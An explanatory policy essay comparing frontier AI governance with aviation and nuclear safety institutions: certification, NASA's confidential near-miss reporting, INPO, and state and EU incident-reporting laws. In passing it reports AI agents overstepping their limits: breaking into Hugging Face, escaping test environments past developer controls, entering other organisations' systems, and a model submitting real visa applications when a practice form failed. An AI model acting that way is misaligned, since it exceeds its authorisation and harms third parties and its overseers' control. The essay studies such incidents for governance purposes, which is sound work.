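# What AI governance can learn from aviation safety: whistleblowers, incident reporting and regulators

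## What makes up aviation's safety system, and why compare AI developers with it?

Aviation safety is the work of preventing aircraft accidents and learning from those that happen. In commercial flying, this work is divided, largely by law, among manufacturers, airlines, public regulators, flight crews and accident investigators. For some years researchers have proposed this arrangement as a model for artificial intelligence, and in particular for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a system as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. They also argue that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Airliners are among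 the most closely scrutinised products, which is one reason people compare AI development with aviation.

### The life of an aircraft type

An aircraft manufacturer must show, through analysis and testing, that each new type it designs meets published safety requirements. A regulator decides whether it does. In the United States this is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and in the EU it is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Certification is the regulator's formal finding, before anyone uses a design, that it meets those requirements. This means the company that wants to sell the aircraft does not decide whether it is safe enough. In practice, though, the FAA lets some of a manufacturer's own employees make safety findings on its behalf. This practice, called delegation, contributed to the failures behind the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019.

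Airlines then fly the aircraft and are responsible for keeping each one in the condition the regulator approved and for training the people who fly and repair it. The regulator licenses pilots and mechanics and certifies the airline itself, so permission to carry passengers depends on more than a sound design.

Once the type is in service, every flight yields information about it. *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, by the aviation professor James Higgins (October 2025), describes two sources of this information. The first is flight data recorders, which investigators have long used to reconstruct crashes. Analysts now study the recordings from every flight, and can see that approaches to a certain runway are getting too fast or badly aligned before anyone has a landing accident there. The second is safety reports, which anyone who works in the system can file without punishment.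 Higgins thinks some would hesitate without a guarantee of anonymity. In the US the best-known channel for these reports is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it, so the reports do not go straight to the agency that could penalise the reporter.

Much of what arrives this way concerns near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. An airliner that comes in too fast and off the centreline, and lands safely anyway, is an example. An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or acted outside its intended limits, so many near misses are incidents too. (Aviation law uses the word more narrowly, for occurrences that fall short of an accident.)

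When an airliner crashes in the US, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) works out why. It is separate from the FAA because the FAA's own decisions may be among the causes. The board can recommend changes but cannot order them. After a mid-air collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, it made 33 recommendations to the FAA, and in September 2026 it called the FAA's responses to 11 of them "unacceptable" (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). The FAA had not agreed to mandate ADS-B In, a cockpit system that shows pilots the traffic around them. According to the board's chair, the system could have alerted the airliner's pilot 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. An investigator inside the FAA could hardly have published such criticism of the agency.

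If the regulator accepts a finding, it can require every operator of that aircraft type to act on it. *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) describes this system as institutions that turn one operator's failure into mandatory changes for all the others. Finding the cause of a crash can take enormous effort. After Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, agencies spent two years looking for the fuselage on the ocean floor.

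All of these bodies depend on people passing on what they know, which a statute can only partly compel. Much of the rest depends on safety culture, the shared habits and beliefs that decide how an organisation treats risk when safety conflicts with schedule or cost. The World Economic Forum's 2022 article *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* describes a 1978 flight from Denver whose crew failed to make the captain understand that fuel was running low. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb of Portland, killing ten people. The disaster led to crew resource management, training in group decisions, leadership and situational awareness that all flight crew now have to take.

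### The safety record

The airlines' trade body, IATA (2026), counted eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or one for every 4.8 million flights. With so few accidents, the rate varies a lot from year to year, so five-year averages are a better guide. These improved from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, a fall of more than a third in the accident rate. Deaths on board vary far more. They rose from 244 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, and two crashes, Air India 171 and the Washington collision, accounted for over three quarters of the 2025 total.

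These figures cover commercial flights by aircraft with a maximum take-off weight of at least 5,700 kilograms, excluding executive jets and test flights. Damage alone can make an event an accident if the repair costs more than $1 million or a tenth of the aircraft's reserve value, whichever is lower. IATA has not adjusted the $1 million threshold for inflation since 2005, so its rate for all accidents, 1.32 per million flights in 2025, now includes milder damage than it used to. Frontier AI has no agreed equivalent of a flight or an accident, so nobody can yet give an accident rate for it that is comparable with aviation's.

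US airlines have had no passenger deaths in 10 of the last 15 years, by Bauranov's count. Accident rates elsewhere vary widely. In 2025, African carriers had 7.86 accidents of all kinds per million flights, and North Asian carriers had 0.16. Those rates are based on only seven accidents and one accident respectively, but the five-year averages (9.37 and 0.18) show a similar gap. Accident investigation is also uneven. The Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, requires the state where an accident happens to investigate it, but IATA found that states had completed only 63% of the reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 in line with the treaty.

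It is hard to say how much each part of the safety system contributed to aviation's record, because engines and navigation improved over the same decades. IATA's operational safety audit is one such part, and airlines on its register had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines, according to IATA. But careful airlines are probably more likely to sign up for an audit, so the audit may not have caused the difference.

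### The same jobs at AI developers

Set beside aviation, US federal law on frontier AI was sparse in December 2026.

| Question | US aviation | Frontier AI, US federal level, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who certifies? | The FAA, before a type enters service | Nobody under a statute; the administration in effect approves releases |
| Who receives reports? | NASA's confidential reporting system, and the FAA | No body with a legal mandate |
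| Who investigates? | The NTSB | No dedicated body; companies, prosecutors and courts, case by case |
| Who protects employees who speak up? | The Department of Labor, under an aviation whistleblower law known as AIR21 | General whistleblower law, for some kinds of report |

The first cell is empty in law but partly filled in practice. The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. That approach is still some way short of certification, because Congress has set no safety requirements for a model to meet and a later administration could drop the practice.

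Outside checks on the developers' own safety work are voluntary. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House, which provides for internal controls, independent audits and a board committee to review progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the announcement included no means of enforcement; "morally binding" was President Trump's phrase. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that followed in December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors have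 no deadline for finishing their work. An airline that neglected a comparable legal duty could lose its permission to fly, whereas a developer that misses these dates breaks only a voluntary commitment.

Federal law provides no dedicated body for AI incident reports and investigations. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would have set national standards for incident reporting and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since put forward a revised text. Like the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, it would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. None of the three bills had become law by early December.

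The position of employees is the least clear. General federal law protects some whistleblowers (insiders who report wrongdoing or danger), such as those who report securities fraud at a listed company. But an employee may need to warn that a model is dangerous when no one has committed fraud or broken any other law. In September 2026, a coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) still listed whistleblower protection among the measures that deserved Congress's attention.

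State law provides some regulation. California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in 2025. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how the state implements it will matter across the US and abroad.

### Where the comparison came from

Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the NTSB, compared aviation with self-driving cars before the current debate about AI. In 2017 he argued that the cars' makers could study aviation's decades of experience with automation and avoid repeating its mistakes. In a later article, *Self Driving Safety Steps Into The Unknown*, he instead emphasized safety problems in such cars that go well beyond anything aviation had faced.

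Will Hunt's *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (University of California, Berkeley, 2020) was an early use of the aviation comparison in AI policy. Hunt examined whether competition pushes companies to cut corners on safety as they adopt AI. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, reports that Hunt's preliminary findings, from interviews with practitioners, pointed instead to a "gentle race to the top" in aviation. Firms used AI for route planning and predictive maintenance but did not give it full control of the flight, and they invested in testing unprompted. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, many airlines objected, and Airbus retracted it. Hunt wanted policymakers to invest more in testing AI systems, and regulators to develop standards together and encourage firms to share information about failures.

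However, he studied AI in the aviation industry. Aviation firms have good reason to be cautious with a new technology, since a crash can lead to fines and lose them contracts and passengers for years. Their caution is weak evidence of how companies whose product is AI will behave.

The World Economic Forum article applied the comparison to the AI industry itself, proposing communication training for AI teams and separate licences for people who build AI systems and people who operate them. It also proposed a confidential database where AI professionals could raise concerns, and a separate database for users. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) looked to aviation software for rules on liability, and also drew on nuclear energy, cybersecurity and healthcare. They argued that secrecy at AI labs makes it hard to verify safety claims or establish who is liable when harm occurs, so they proposed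 a comprehensive system of safety documentation.

In October 2025, Higgins suggested that AI companies, regulators and academics form a safety forum modelled on the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. Industry, labour and government bodies formed that team in 1997 to search shared data for hazards before they caused accidents, and its members decided early on that airlines would not compete on safety. AI companies today remind Higgins of early aviation because each firm apparently works on safety by itself and mostly reacts to mistakes. He also imagines a button on every AI product that would send reports of unsafe output to both the company and the forum.

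In Higgins's own history, President Roosevelt signed the Civil Aeronautics Act in 1938, almost sixty years before the voluntary team. The Act created a federal aviation authority with an Air Safety Board. The team added cooperation to an industry that already had a regulator, mandatory certification and an official investigator. It may be hard to copy for AI, which would have to start with none of these at federal level. The button may also produce less useful reports than aviation gets, because many of aviation's reports come from trained people who know what normal operation looks like, and most chatbot users do not. This is an argument for keeping professionals' reports apart from users' complaints, as the World Economic Forum article proposed.

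### Why it became pressing in autumn 2026

Until 2026 the comparison appeared mostly in research papers and opinion articles. Then AI developers ran into the kinds of dispute that aviation's institutions exist to handle. OpenAI dismissed three employees who say it punished them for being outspoken about safety. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the company says they mishandled sensitive information. The case matters beyond the people involved because every reporting system depends on what colleagues expect to happen to them if they raise concerns. *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News) reports the three researchers' claim that safety workers will now be afraid to do so. If they are right, workers will stop giving warnings whether or not the dismissals were justified.

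Investigators cannot look into an incident they have not heard of. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories complained to the Senate that AI companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. When an incident does become public, courts end up doing much of the investigators' work. OpenAI faces a class action over a break-in by its AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Duball reports that the plaintiffs argue it is no defence that the agents acted autonomously. A court hearing such a case has to establish what happened without an accident report from a body like the NTSB, and judge the developer's conduct without a certification standard.

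Congress has competing bills before it. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent organisations to verify models, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but object that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect. The FAA has long faced a similar choice about how much checking to do itself and how much to delegate.

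## Why did airlines and nuclear plants cooperate on safety, and will AI developers?

Airlines that compete for the same passengers share safety information with each other, and the companies that run American nuclear plants review each other's work. No law forced them to start. They did it out of self-interest, because an accident at one company can cost all the others money.

### One company's accident hurts the rest

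Most passengers cannot judge how well an airline maintains its aircraft, but they hear about crashes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that customers can see an industry's reputation more easily than the quality of one firm's product. Demand for flying has dropped after fatal accidents and after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and airlines that did nothing wrong bore some of the loss.

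Nuclear power is the clearest example of how one company's accident can harm its whole industry. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody at the plant died, but the public and regulators turned against the whole American industry, which became less profitable and grew more slowly. US plant owners realised that they were "hostages of each other", as a 1996 history cited by Trout puts it, and that they would have to police each other. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, including many that had worked normally.

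A shared reputation does not produce cooperation by itself, though. A company that skimps on safety still benefits from its more careful competitors' good name, so each is tempted to leave the expense to the others. Companies also have a reason to keep embarrassing facts quiet. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the manufacturer, damaging evidence began to come out about how the plant had been run and about the manufacturer's quality control. The same fear that made other plant owners police each other led them to press for a settlement that would keep evidence from the public, and the case ended abruptly out of court.

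Airlines do not compete on safety, so an airline gives up little when it tells the others about a hazard. AI developers do compete on everyday reliability. As Trout notes, a firm that stopped its models from making up facts would gain a substantial advantage, and it would presumably want to keep the method to itself. Preventing rare catastrophes, however, wins few customers, so developers lose less by sharing that kind of safety work but are also tempted to do too little of it.

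### How the Commercial Aviation Safety Team works

Insurers contributed to some of aviation's earliest cooperation on safety. In the 1940s, smoke from an electrical fault filled the cockpit of a TWA airliner, which crashed near Reading, Pennsylvania, killing five crew members. Jerome Lederer, who was working for a pool of aviation insurance companies, then called a meeting in New York that led to the Flight Safety Foundation. Its main purpose was to spread safety information across competing companies and national borders.

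The Commercial Aviation Safety Team followed in 1997. US airlines had suffered several prominent accidents between 1994 and 1996. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, says these raised doubts about whether a good accident record reliably indicated a healthy system. The FAA decided to work with the industry, and it sits on the team alongside NASA.

The team's analysts use the pooled flight recordings and staff reports to rank the causes of accidents, so that members work on the riskiest first. Government and industry members then recommend fixes, which airlines adopt voluntarily. According to MITRE, the team also tracks the effect of those fixes. Pooling matters because a single airline may see too few cases to notice a pattern. If ten airlines each had two badly aligned approaches to the same runway in a year, each might blame its own pilots, but an analyst who saw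 all twenty would suspect the approach procedure.

According to ISHN, a workplace safety magazine, the team cut the fatality rate by more than 80% in less than ten years. The magazine says the changes also improved productivity, and that this matters because safety measures that hurt profits rarely last.

It is less clear how much of the fall the team caused. The team started work after a run of bad years, and accident rates tend to fall after such a run anyway. Aircraft were also improving, and because the team worked with the whole US industry at once, there is no similar group of airlines to compare against. But ISHN describes the fatality rate before 1997 as stubbornly flat, even though aircraft were improving then too. The team probably deserves a good part of the credit, but the 80% is the industry's total improvement, including any from other causes.

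### How nuclear plants grade each other

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the US industry founded after Three Mile Island, goes further. It inspects its members.

Plants send INPO data, from the performance of single components to the number of unplanned events. In the American Nuclear Society interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place explains that a station with three reactors, such as Oconee in South Carolina, can compare them with each other, while head office can compare its plants with the entire industry. INPO also sends teams to review plants. If a review or regular monitoring reveals a large enough gap, INPO records it as an area for improvement. INPO gives operators report cards and recommendations.

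INPO cannot fine or close a plant, so much of the pressure to act on its grades comes from other utilities. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, says that the industry oversees INPO but also gave it ample authority to pressure individual members. Executives at a well-run plant have a strong reason to press a badly run one to improve, because an accident there could shut them down too.

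Utilities also face financial pressure. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer owned by its policyholders, sells policies only to INPO members and considers INPO's inspections when setting premiums, so a poor review can raise a utility's premiums before anything goes wrong. If a company ignores both its peers and its insurer, the NRC can revoke its licence. Trout reports an argument that self-regulation in the industry lasts only because companies fear that stricter rules would follow if it failed.

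Trout considers this an unusually effective case of self-regulation. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), by the industry's trade body, NEI, lists INPO as only one of several causes of better performance, along with the utilities' safety culture, a strong independent regulator and that regulator's decision to concentrate on the largest risks. A trade body has reason to give the industry all the credit, so NEI's praise for the regulator is worth taking seriously.

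Jack Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, complains that the big utilities control INPO and don't want new competitors. He also says that a plant's dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium, and that nobody at INPO weighs safety against cost. A similar body for AI, run by the largest developers, could easily set requirements that are too expensive for start-ups.

### What the two bodies depended on

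In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power. They argue that voluntary initiatives can play an important part in governing frontier AI because these initiatives use firms' expertise and resources, and can reduce risk without burdening firms excessively. Five of their seven recommendations are for industry consortia, and the other two are for national regulators.

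The histories of the two bodies suggest when such initiatives work. Members stood to lose from each other's accidents, and nearly every company that could cause an accident was a member. They shared data about their own operations, including what had gone wrong. In nuclear power, people from outside the company also evaluated its plants, and a poor evaluation had consequences for the company. In both industries, a regulator with real powers backed the voluntary body.

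Hospitals have looked at the same model. *A powerful idea from the nuclear industry* (2013), from the Armstrong Institute, a patient-safety centre at Johns Hopkins, recommends voluntary, non-punitive reviews by people from several disciplines. That is hard to reconcile with INPO's link to insurance premiums. Staff may speak more freely to a reviewer who cannot punish them, but a company can also ignore such a reviewer more easily.

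### The Frontier Model Forum and the White House Accord

AI developers have two similar arrangements. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share information about frontier AI risks. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes the agreement's deliberately narrow scope. Members may share information about weaknesses in models, such as ways to get round their safeguards. They may also share information about threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and about capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example with biological weapons. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security.

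The other is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities of 29 September 2026, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems;
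- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these.

AI developers have not suffered much from each other's accidents so far. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as a response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. At the time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to more than $2 trillion. Investors evidently did not think the failures had ruined the industry's reputation. A real disaster might change that. Trout expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to damage every developer, but nuclear companies founded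 INPO only after the original Three Mile Island accident.

Elon Musk's xAI signed the accord but is not a member of the Forum, while Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but did not sign the accord. No Chinese developer has joined either. An AI developer can leave the Forum and keep selling the same products, whereas a nuclear utility that left INPO would lose access to the industry's insurer.

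The Forum comes closest to aviation in how its members share what went wrong. Its brief recommends voluntary channels for near misses that fall below the threshold for a formal report, and the accord adds regular meetings on standards and best practices. However, the Forum's three categories cover models and attackers, and leave out failures of management. On the day the accord was signed, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An INPO team would look for that kind of failure.

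The Forum also worries that companies will share less if sharing means they must report to regulators. This concern is fair, and aviation has its own protections for people who report. But the FAA sits on the airlines' safety team and sees what the members see. The Forum has so far tested sharing only among its member companies, and is still exploring what to share with governments.

**Does anyone outside the company judge it?** Under the Forum's agreement, members exchange information, but there are no inspections or grades. The accord is stronger because it calls for an external auditor, but each company picks its own, and the results go to a committee of the company's board. INPO holds every plant to the same objectives and criteria, so it can tell a company that it is doing worse than its peers. *Beyond Training* (2026), an analysis of how to govern AI models in use, warns of the risks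 when the same actors play several roles at once.

Neither arrangement penalizes a bad result, and no insurer makes up for this yet. According to Trout, current AI insurance covers small and medium-sized product failures, but insurers typically exclude catastrophes. Trout wants the law to require the leading developers to insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through a mutual like the nuclear industry's. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.) Insurance does not guarantee safety. Insurers have sometimes priced risks too low to win business or settled for box-ticking, and the operators of Three Mile Island had insurance before the accident.

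The accord has no regulator behind it, and the prospect of one is distant. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but President Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said it showed the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. If developers expect Sacks's view to prevail, they have little reason to fear the consequences if self-policing fails.

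### Speed against disclosure

The main arguments for voluntary schemes are that they are quick and that the firms know the technology best. *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability*, by BBB National Programs, which itself runs self-regulation programmes, argues that new capabilities appear faster than agencies can write rules. The timing so far supports this, as the Forum's members have been sharing information since 2025 while Congress is still debating its bills. RAND, a research institute that studied security rules in industries including nuclear, chemicals and health care, warns that overly strict requirements could hold back innovation and shut out small firms. But it also doubts that self-regulation is adequate while competitive pressure is strong and companies' approaches differ.

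Critics object that a company decides for itself what outsiders learn. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rated accountability as "failing" for the promises developers made at the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit, because that accountability rested entirely on the companies' own reports. In its account of its first year, the Forum likewise says that sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms but names none, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

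The companies do disclose some bad news. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI have reported similar incidents. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether there were others. The accord's auditors could find out, but the public and other developers will learn what they find only if it is shared beyond the companies' boards.

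AI developers will probably keep warning each other about attacks and dangerous capabilities, which requires little sacrifice and protects them all. Letting a competitor's engineers inspect and grade their safety work is a much bigger step. The nuclear industry agreed to this after a meltdown, when its regulator could already revoke its licences.

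## Can AI developers copy aviation's confidential reporting of near misses?

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a system for warning pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later the crew of TWA flight 514 made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts how that crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

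The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but soon decided that more people would report if NASA, which cannot punish them, collected the reports. NASA has run the system since April 1976, with FAA funding.

### From the cockpit to the database

Suppose a pilot misreads a clearance, drops below the safe altitude, notices in time and lands normally. She can report this online or on a paper form. A strip at the top of the form carries her name and contact details, and the rest describes what happened. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen the report within five working days and decide how to handle it. The staff are pilots, retired controllers and mechanics, and NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time. The pilot's name has to stay on the report at first because an analyst may phone her to clear up a detail. If the controller also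 reported the event, the analysts combine the two accounts into one record.

NASA then sends the strip back to the pilot, deletes whatever else could identify the people involved, and destroys the original. Fewer than 20% of reports go into a searchable public database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

When a report reveals a fixable hazard, the analysts send an alert, without names, to whoever is in charge of it. NASA cannot order a fix. In 2023 it sent the FAA an alert about a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. The FAA found that its charts disagreed about the loop's direction and arranged a correction. Another alert that year led Los Angeles airport to promise a larger painted X on pavement that crews might mistake for a taxiway.

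The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now usually gets more than 10,000. It has issued about 8,150 alerts from 2.3 million reports, or about one for every 280. Most reports therefore change nothing by themselves, but they are useful because a researcher can later look up, say, every report of a confused clearance at one airport.

### What the pilot gets in return

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that governs the scheme, gives the pilot two kinds of protection. The FAA will not use her report, or anything derived from it, to take action against her. And if it learns of her mistake some other way, perhaps from the controller, it may still record a violation but will not fine her or suspend her licence, as long as:

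- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that she lacks the competence or qualifications to fly;
- the FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- she can prove that she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she became aware of it or should have done.

The returned strip is her proof. Only the ban on using reports is also in federal regulations. The waiver of penalties is FAA policy.

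Reports of accidents and crimes get neither protection. NASA forwards them with the names attached, sending accident reports to the NTSB and the FAA, and crime reports to the Justice Department and the FAA. If a pilot reports that she deliberately broke a rule without committing a crime, her report stays confidential, but the FAA can punish her if it learns of the violation independently. The FAA says that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

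These conditions apply a rule that people in aviation call just culture. Staff can report honest mistakes without punishment, because pilots would hide their mistakes if airlines punished every one. Recklessness and deliberate violations still bring penalties, since otherwise a reckless pilot could file a form and carry on. It can be hard to tell an honest mistake from a reckless one. NASA never has to, because it collects reports without judging anyone, and the FAA has to only when it hears of a violation from another source.

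The EU goes further with Regulation 376/2014, which requires pilots, engineers, controllers and certain other staff to report events that pose a significant risk to safety, even if nobody was hurt. The regulation also sets up voluntary channels for other reports, and it bars employers from penalising staff over what they report, except for wilful misconduct or blatant disregard of an obvious risk. The American waiver binds only the FAA, so US pilots need some other protection against punishment by their airlines.

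### Does reporting prevent accidents?

NASA credits the system with helping to bring about several reforms, including equipment that warns crews of an impending collision and the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical phases of flight. But NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented.

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) tested whether US airlines became safer after near misses. The study used data from 1990 to 2007 and compared each airline with itself over time. Airlines improved after their own accidents, other companies' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses without a clear warning of danger.

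That finding is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the ASRS. People already notice the obvious near misses, so a reporting system should be most useful for the less obvious ones, but airlines failed to learn from those. Collecting reports is evidently not enough, because someone also has to work out that a harmless-looking event could have killed people. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* examined 2,208 voluntary reports by European commercial pilots and found a similar gap. Confidentiality helped airlines learn, but they still missed opportunities to do so, especially after incidents caused by pilots' poor decisions.

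Counting reports does not settle the question either, because the number can rise when flying becomes more dangerous or when people become more willing to report. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) received 210 employee reports in January 2025 and 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) offers several explanations, including better safety, the end of winter weather and a drop in participation. Reports to NASA fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, but the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so the fall is weak evidence of better safety. Over the long run, reports to NASA have increased about twenty-five-fold while flying has become much safer, so the total probably tracks trust in the system better than danger.

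A regulator who judged AI developers by the number of incidents they report would punish the candid ones. It would do better to check whether anything changes after a report. Pierobon (2026) argues in *Trusting the Process* that voluntary reporting systems work only if staff believe that a report will bring a meaningful response.

### What the law makes AI developers report

Three American states and the EU have passed laws that require developers to report some incidents. California's law already applies, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Many of the Illinois obligations begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

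| Question | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report? | Developers of models whose training took more than 10^26 operations | All frontier developers | Frontier developers | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models |
| What must they report? | "Critical safety incidents" | The same | Essentially the same | "Serious incidents" |
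| To whom? | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | State authorities | The EU's AI Office |
| How fast? | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Do near misses count? | Only some cases in which a model deceives its developer | As in California | Essentially as in California | Not under the Act's definition |
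| Does internal testing count? | Yes, for incidents that fit the definition | As in California | Probably as in California | Unclear |

California requires developers to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Mayer Brown, 2025). The reporting duty in California and New York applies to developers of any size, but both states place further duties on large developers. California defines these as developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's fines for large developers are small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. They are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

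The deadlines matter less than the definition. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, reproduce California's, which covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
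- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

California officials said that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents did not meet this threshold. Stolen weights and loss of control count only if someone is killed or hurt, and nobody was. The law reserves "catastrophic" for mass casualties or enormous financial damage, and the break-in caused neither. Deception is the closest fit, since the agents got past OpenAI's controls and out of a test environment, but that clause also requires them to have used deception against OpenAI in a way that demonstrated a much larger danger.

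Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that no breakout, in which an AI agent leaves the environment its developer confined it to, has clearly met the threshold for mandatory reporting so far. New York and Illinois will require reports sooner, but of essentially the same rare events. The duty to report also applies only to frontier models, so a company that makes them may not have to report an incident with one of its smaller models.

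Part of the explanation may be that the laws' designers expected trouble to come mainly after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, recommended incident reporting as a way to monitor what AI does once people are using it. Most of the 2026 breakouts began in tests. SB 53 does cover a developer's internal use of its models, and according to Counsel Stack, a report must state whether the incident involved such use. But a developer has to report an internal failure only if it meets the law's definition of an incident.

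In Europe, by contrast, the same break-in led to an investigation after OpenAI reported it to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient. It is uncertain whether OpenAI had to report it. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission says serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. The Act sets reporting deadlines of between 2 and 15 days for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category, but has only the vaguer wording in the table for general-purpose models.

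These laws also do little to pass on warnings. California's emergency office must send the governor and legislature an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information. If the 1974 near miss at Dulles had gone into such a report, it would have appeared only as part of a total, months after TWA 514 crashed. The arrangement includes nothing like NASA's alerts, and GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara, criticises the EU's rules because they do not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry either.

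### What developers disclosed anyway

Because these duties are so narrow, much of what the public knows about recent failures comes from the developers. In October 2026 Anthropic published the most detailed account so far of near misses at an AI company.

Hoefer (2026) retells the main case in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

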